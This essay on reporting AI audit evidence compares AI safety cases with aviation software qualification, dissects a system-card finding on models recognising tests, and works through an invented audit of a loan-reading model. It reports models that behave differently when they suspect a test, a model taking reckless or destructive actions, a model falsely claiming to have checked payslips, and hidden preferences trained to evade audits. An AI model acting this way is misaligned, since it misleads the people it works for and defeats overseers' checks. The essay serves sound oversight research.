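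In aviation, the standard DO-330 covers the tools used to build and check software. A tool that generates flight code needs the strictest qualification because it can introduce a fault. An analyser usually needs only the lowest of five levels because the worst it can do is miss a fault. For the two most critical classes of software, the requirement rises by one level if the manufacturer also uses the analyser's results to justify skipping some other check. Qualification applies to a particular use of the tool, so a new version or purpose must be reassessed.

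The same distinction would be useful for models. Missing a fault can do little harm when a white-box audit is used alongside behavioural tests, but an audit that replaces those tests needs a measured detection rate.

A companion standard, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must justify that the method is sound, state every assumption behind the analysis, and still run some tests on the real hardware.

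A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, engineers might argue that a flight program has no run-time errors because a sound analyser raised no alarms, on the assumption that a sensor never returns more than 500. They then record the counter-argument that a damaged sensor could return 9,999, along with their answer, which might be a circuit that caps the reading. If nobody has an answer, the counter-argument stays in the document as an open problem.

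### What AI developers report now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

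Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is already organised much like a safety case. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims followed by limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The third claim is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and the alignment assessment. Each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each line of evidence alone would lower a 50% probability to 20%, four independent lines would lower it to about 0.4%. But that figure could be far too low if all four depend on the model not recognising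 tests and it does recognise them.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, divides the company's methods into three groups and discusses where each falls short:

- Static evaluations measure known risks. OpenAI discusses them together with two threats to their validity, namely that results may not carry over to real use and that models may recognise the test. A fixed test also can't measure a risk that nobody has thought of.
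- Monitoring covers training and use inside the company, and OpenAI also simulates deployment. Monitors see real work, so recognising tests is less of a problem, but they can overlook misbehaviour they weren't built to detect. A simulation can reveal problems before release only if it resembles real use closely enough.
- In adversarial auditing, somebody actively searches for failures. This can turn up behaviour that no fixed test covers, but a clean result is only as good as the search's detection rate.

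Developers also report faults they have found. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports don't show how many problems remain undiscovered, just as a list of fixed bugs doesn't show how many remain in a program.

Outside auditors have to explain how much they could see. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, does this well in its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2. It dates its observations to 23 September, identifies the version of the model it tested, and explains that it had API access and some information from Anthropic. METR wasn't paid. It drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. It also refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. METR evaluated the model's ability to do AI research, but an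 interpretability audit could open with the same kind of note.

Such notes matter because access can be narrower than it first sounded. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company with limited access. Apollo regards its right to explain these limits publicly as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviours such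 as deception. If Transluce finds no serious flaw, that will be evidence about the evaluations and only indirectly about the models.

### One finding from a system card, taken apart

The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports a white-box finding on whether the model recognises tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it makes. According to the card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

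Anthropic observed the transcripts, the readings and the judge's scores. The claim that the model took the situation for a test is an inference, and it is only as reliable as the tools and the investigator's interpretation of them. The claim that this awareness shaped a choice is a further causal inference. The increase from 36% to 43% also has more than one possible explanation, since the tools might work better on the newer model.

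Testing the causal inference requires an intervention, and cheema finds little or no estimate in the card of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

Researchers could suppress the model's representation of being tested, run the same audits again and compare the results. As a control, they would also need to suppress an unrelated direction equally strongly, since any disturbance might change the model's behavior. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of the original audits. With the representation suppressed, the rate rises to 5% in the 43% of audits with high scores and stays at 1% in the other audits and in the control. The overall rate would then be 0.43 × 5% + 0.57 × 1%, or 2.7%, so the original audit would have understated the rate by nearly two thirds.

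Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic has suppressed awareness of tests in several earlier models, including Mythos Preview.

Summaries often merge these steps. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that they are transgressive. Anthropic observed the actions but inferred the awareness, and it doesn't say in that sentence whether the model would have stopped without the awareness or acted differently if the awareness had been stronger. Given the results of Karvonen and colleagues, a report should also state what an auditor would have concluded from the transcript alone.

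### Standards for checking interpretability claims

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of interpretability, along with failures in deployment, misuse by attackers and neglect of other research. They propose guardrails for automated interpretability and discuss how to combine it with human analysis. One practical way to combine them could be to have people check a random sample of an agent's claims. If they found no errors in 60 claims, the error rate would be below about 5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

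*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for shared standards for judging interpretability claims. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. A reader of only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

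They list common mistakes and a check for each. Researchers who choose favourable examples should also test random ones and publish the failures. If an explanation fits the original data, they should test it on new data and altered inputs. They should also run the tool on a network with random weights, where there is nothing to find. If it reports a "deception feature" there, the same report about a trained model is not evidence of one. Claims based on a correlation should be tested with an intervention.

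Interventions can mislead too, as Lan and colleagues show for activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, x, then repeats the corrupted run with component k's activation copied from the normal run. The component's score is

Δ(k) = F(patched model, x) − F(original model, x)

where F measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. A large score suggests that the component matters, but the ranking can depend on the choice of F. Suppose patching component A raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 88% on one prompt, and patching B raises it from 0.1% to 5% on another. A looks more important if F is the probability, since it gains 38 percentage points to B's 5. If F is the logarithm of the odds, B looks more important, gaining about 4 to A's 2. An audit report therefore has to name the measure, and preferably give the result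 for both.

Lan and colleagues also want a record of which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. If a tool turned out to be faulty, auditors could use this record to find every conclusion that relied on it. They want the guidelines to set minimum requirements that the research community can revise, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. For example, a study could pass every check above but still have examined the wrong layer.

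### A worked audit statement

Suppose a bank uses a language model called Heron to read loan applications and recommend whether to approve them. The bank worries that Heron secretly favours certain people or employers. Its auditors could write the following statement (the model and all the numbers are invented).

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 3, identified by a fingerprint of its weights, with the bank's system prompt of 2 November and randomness switched off. |
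| Property | If two applications differ only in the names of the applicant, employer or street, Heron makes the same recommendation. |
| Checked completely | We ran 200 applications with each of 5,000 employer names, one million runs in all. The recommendations never changed. |
| Checked by sampling | We drew 6,000 applications at random from the first half of the year and ran each with two sets of names. No recommendation changed. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 2,000 such pairs would differ. |
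| Searched | An investigator agent (version 2.3) audited the model five times, using chat, steering and a sparse autoencoder (version 5) at layer 40 of 80. It found no violation. |
| False alarms | The same search wrongly flagged 2 of 40 copies of Heron that we had trained further on harmless data (95% confidence interval 1–17%). |
| Finding with a witness | This fault is outside the stated property. If the applicant asks for a quick decision, Heron sometimes claims to have checked payslips that are not attached. It did so for 9 of 20 letters, which we include. |
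| Lead without a witness | Strengthening a feature for shipping companies raised approvals from 82 to 116 out of 200. We found no employer's name that has this effect. |
| Known blind spots | Other languages, applications of more than ten pages, follow-up questions, internal readings from other layers, and any behaviour that Heron shows only when it doesn't suspect a test. |
| Events that void the result | Further training, merging or compression of the model, a new system prompt, new tools, or a marked change in the applications the bank receives. |
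| Access and independence | The bank paid for the audit. The developer gave us the weights but not the training data. It could ask us to remove trade secrets but not findings. |

The auditors also planted a hidden preference for one employer in each of 60 copies of Heron and ran the same search on them. The last column of the next table shows how a reader who starts with a 10% probability that Heron has such a preference would update it under Bayes' rule, given the measured false-alarm rate of 5%.

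| How the copies learned the preference | Found | 95% confidence interval | Probability after the clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | 17 of 20 | 62–97% | 1.7% |
| From demonstrations | 9 of 20 | 23–68% | 6.0% |
| From demonstrations, with training to conceal it | 3 of 20 | 3–38% | 9.0% |

An average detection rate of 48% would hide that the search reveals almost nothing about a concealed preference. If the true detection rate is at the bottom of the interval in the last row, it is lower than the false-alarm rate, and a clean search would provide no reassurance. The table also assumes that a preference that arose by accident would be about as easy to find as a planted one, which the auditors cannot yet verify.

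The statement separates three strengths of evidence for the same property, much as MISRA C separates its rules. The million runs give a definite answer for those 200 applications and 5,000 names, provided the bank runs Heron on the same software and hardware. The sample supports an upper limit on how often names matter in ordinary use. The search covers unusual cases that the sample would probably miss, but it provides the weakest evidence.

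The auditors list the shipping feature as a lead because steering may have put Heron into a state that no application produces. The bank could give the lead to a second team, which it couldn't do if the auditors had left it out for lack of proof.

"No evidence of misalignment was found" would leave out nearly all of this. The statement would be equally true if a search found 17 of 20 planted preferences, if it found 3 of 20, or if nobody searched. It might be false here, depending on whether inventing a check of payslips counts as misalignment. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has a somewhat better statement, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak," because it specifies the kind of fault (a jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards). One more sentence could add how long people searched and how often the same methods had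 found such jailbreaks in other models.

If the developer trains Heron to stop inventing checks of payslips, the new model needs a new audit. A changed program also needs a new analysis, but Astrée could reanalyse the A340's flight-control software in 80 minutes. Repeating the entire Heron study would take 500 agent audits on the planted and harmless copies alone. The bank might reasonably repeat only the tests on Heron itself and reuse the old detection rates, as long as it discloses in the new statement that nobody has measured those rates on the new model.

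### Will anyone read the caveats?

Most people skip long documents to get to what comes after them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 98% missed a clause in the terms requiring their first-born child as payment. A bank's risk officers have better reasons to read an audit, but professionals can also treat a safety document as a formality. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. About 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still open when the customer accepted it as finished.

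Caveats can also protect their writers more than their readers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough. The experiment was about conflicts of interest, not uncertainty, but an auditor who has written "this audit may have missed faults" could similarly feel less pressure to look for them.

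These are good arguments against long lists of general warnings, but they are weaker against short, specific ones. The warning "Results may not generalise" would protect an auditor in almost any dispute, but it gives the bank nothing to act on. If the report says "We did not test applications in Welsh", the bank can send those applications to a person.

Numbers also convey probability more clearly than words do. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which used "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. Many readers took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they could consult a table of definitions. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers. "Very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" in an AI risk report probably cause the same confusion.

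Giving a numerical range for uncertainty lowered readers' trust only slightly in five experiments by Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), one of them on the BBC News website. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it more. These results may reassure auditors who fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them their readers' trust. However, the experiments used news items about facts such as unemployment figures, so risk officers who read about hidden behaviour in a model may react differently.

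For Heron, the auditors could put two sentences above the table: "Changing names never changed a recommendation in our tests. If someone had trained Heron to conceal a preference, we would probably have missed it, because we found only 3 of 20 such preferences." They could then show the statement to a few people at the bank and ask how likely a concealed preference is now if it was 10% likely before the audit. If most of them answer 1%, the statement needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.
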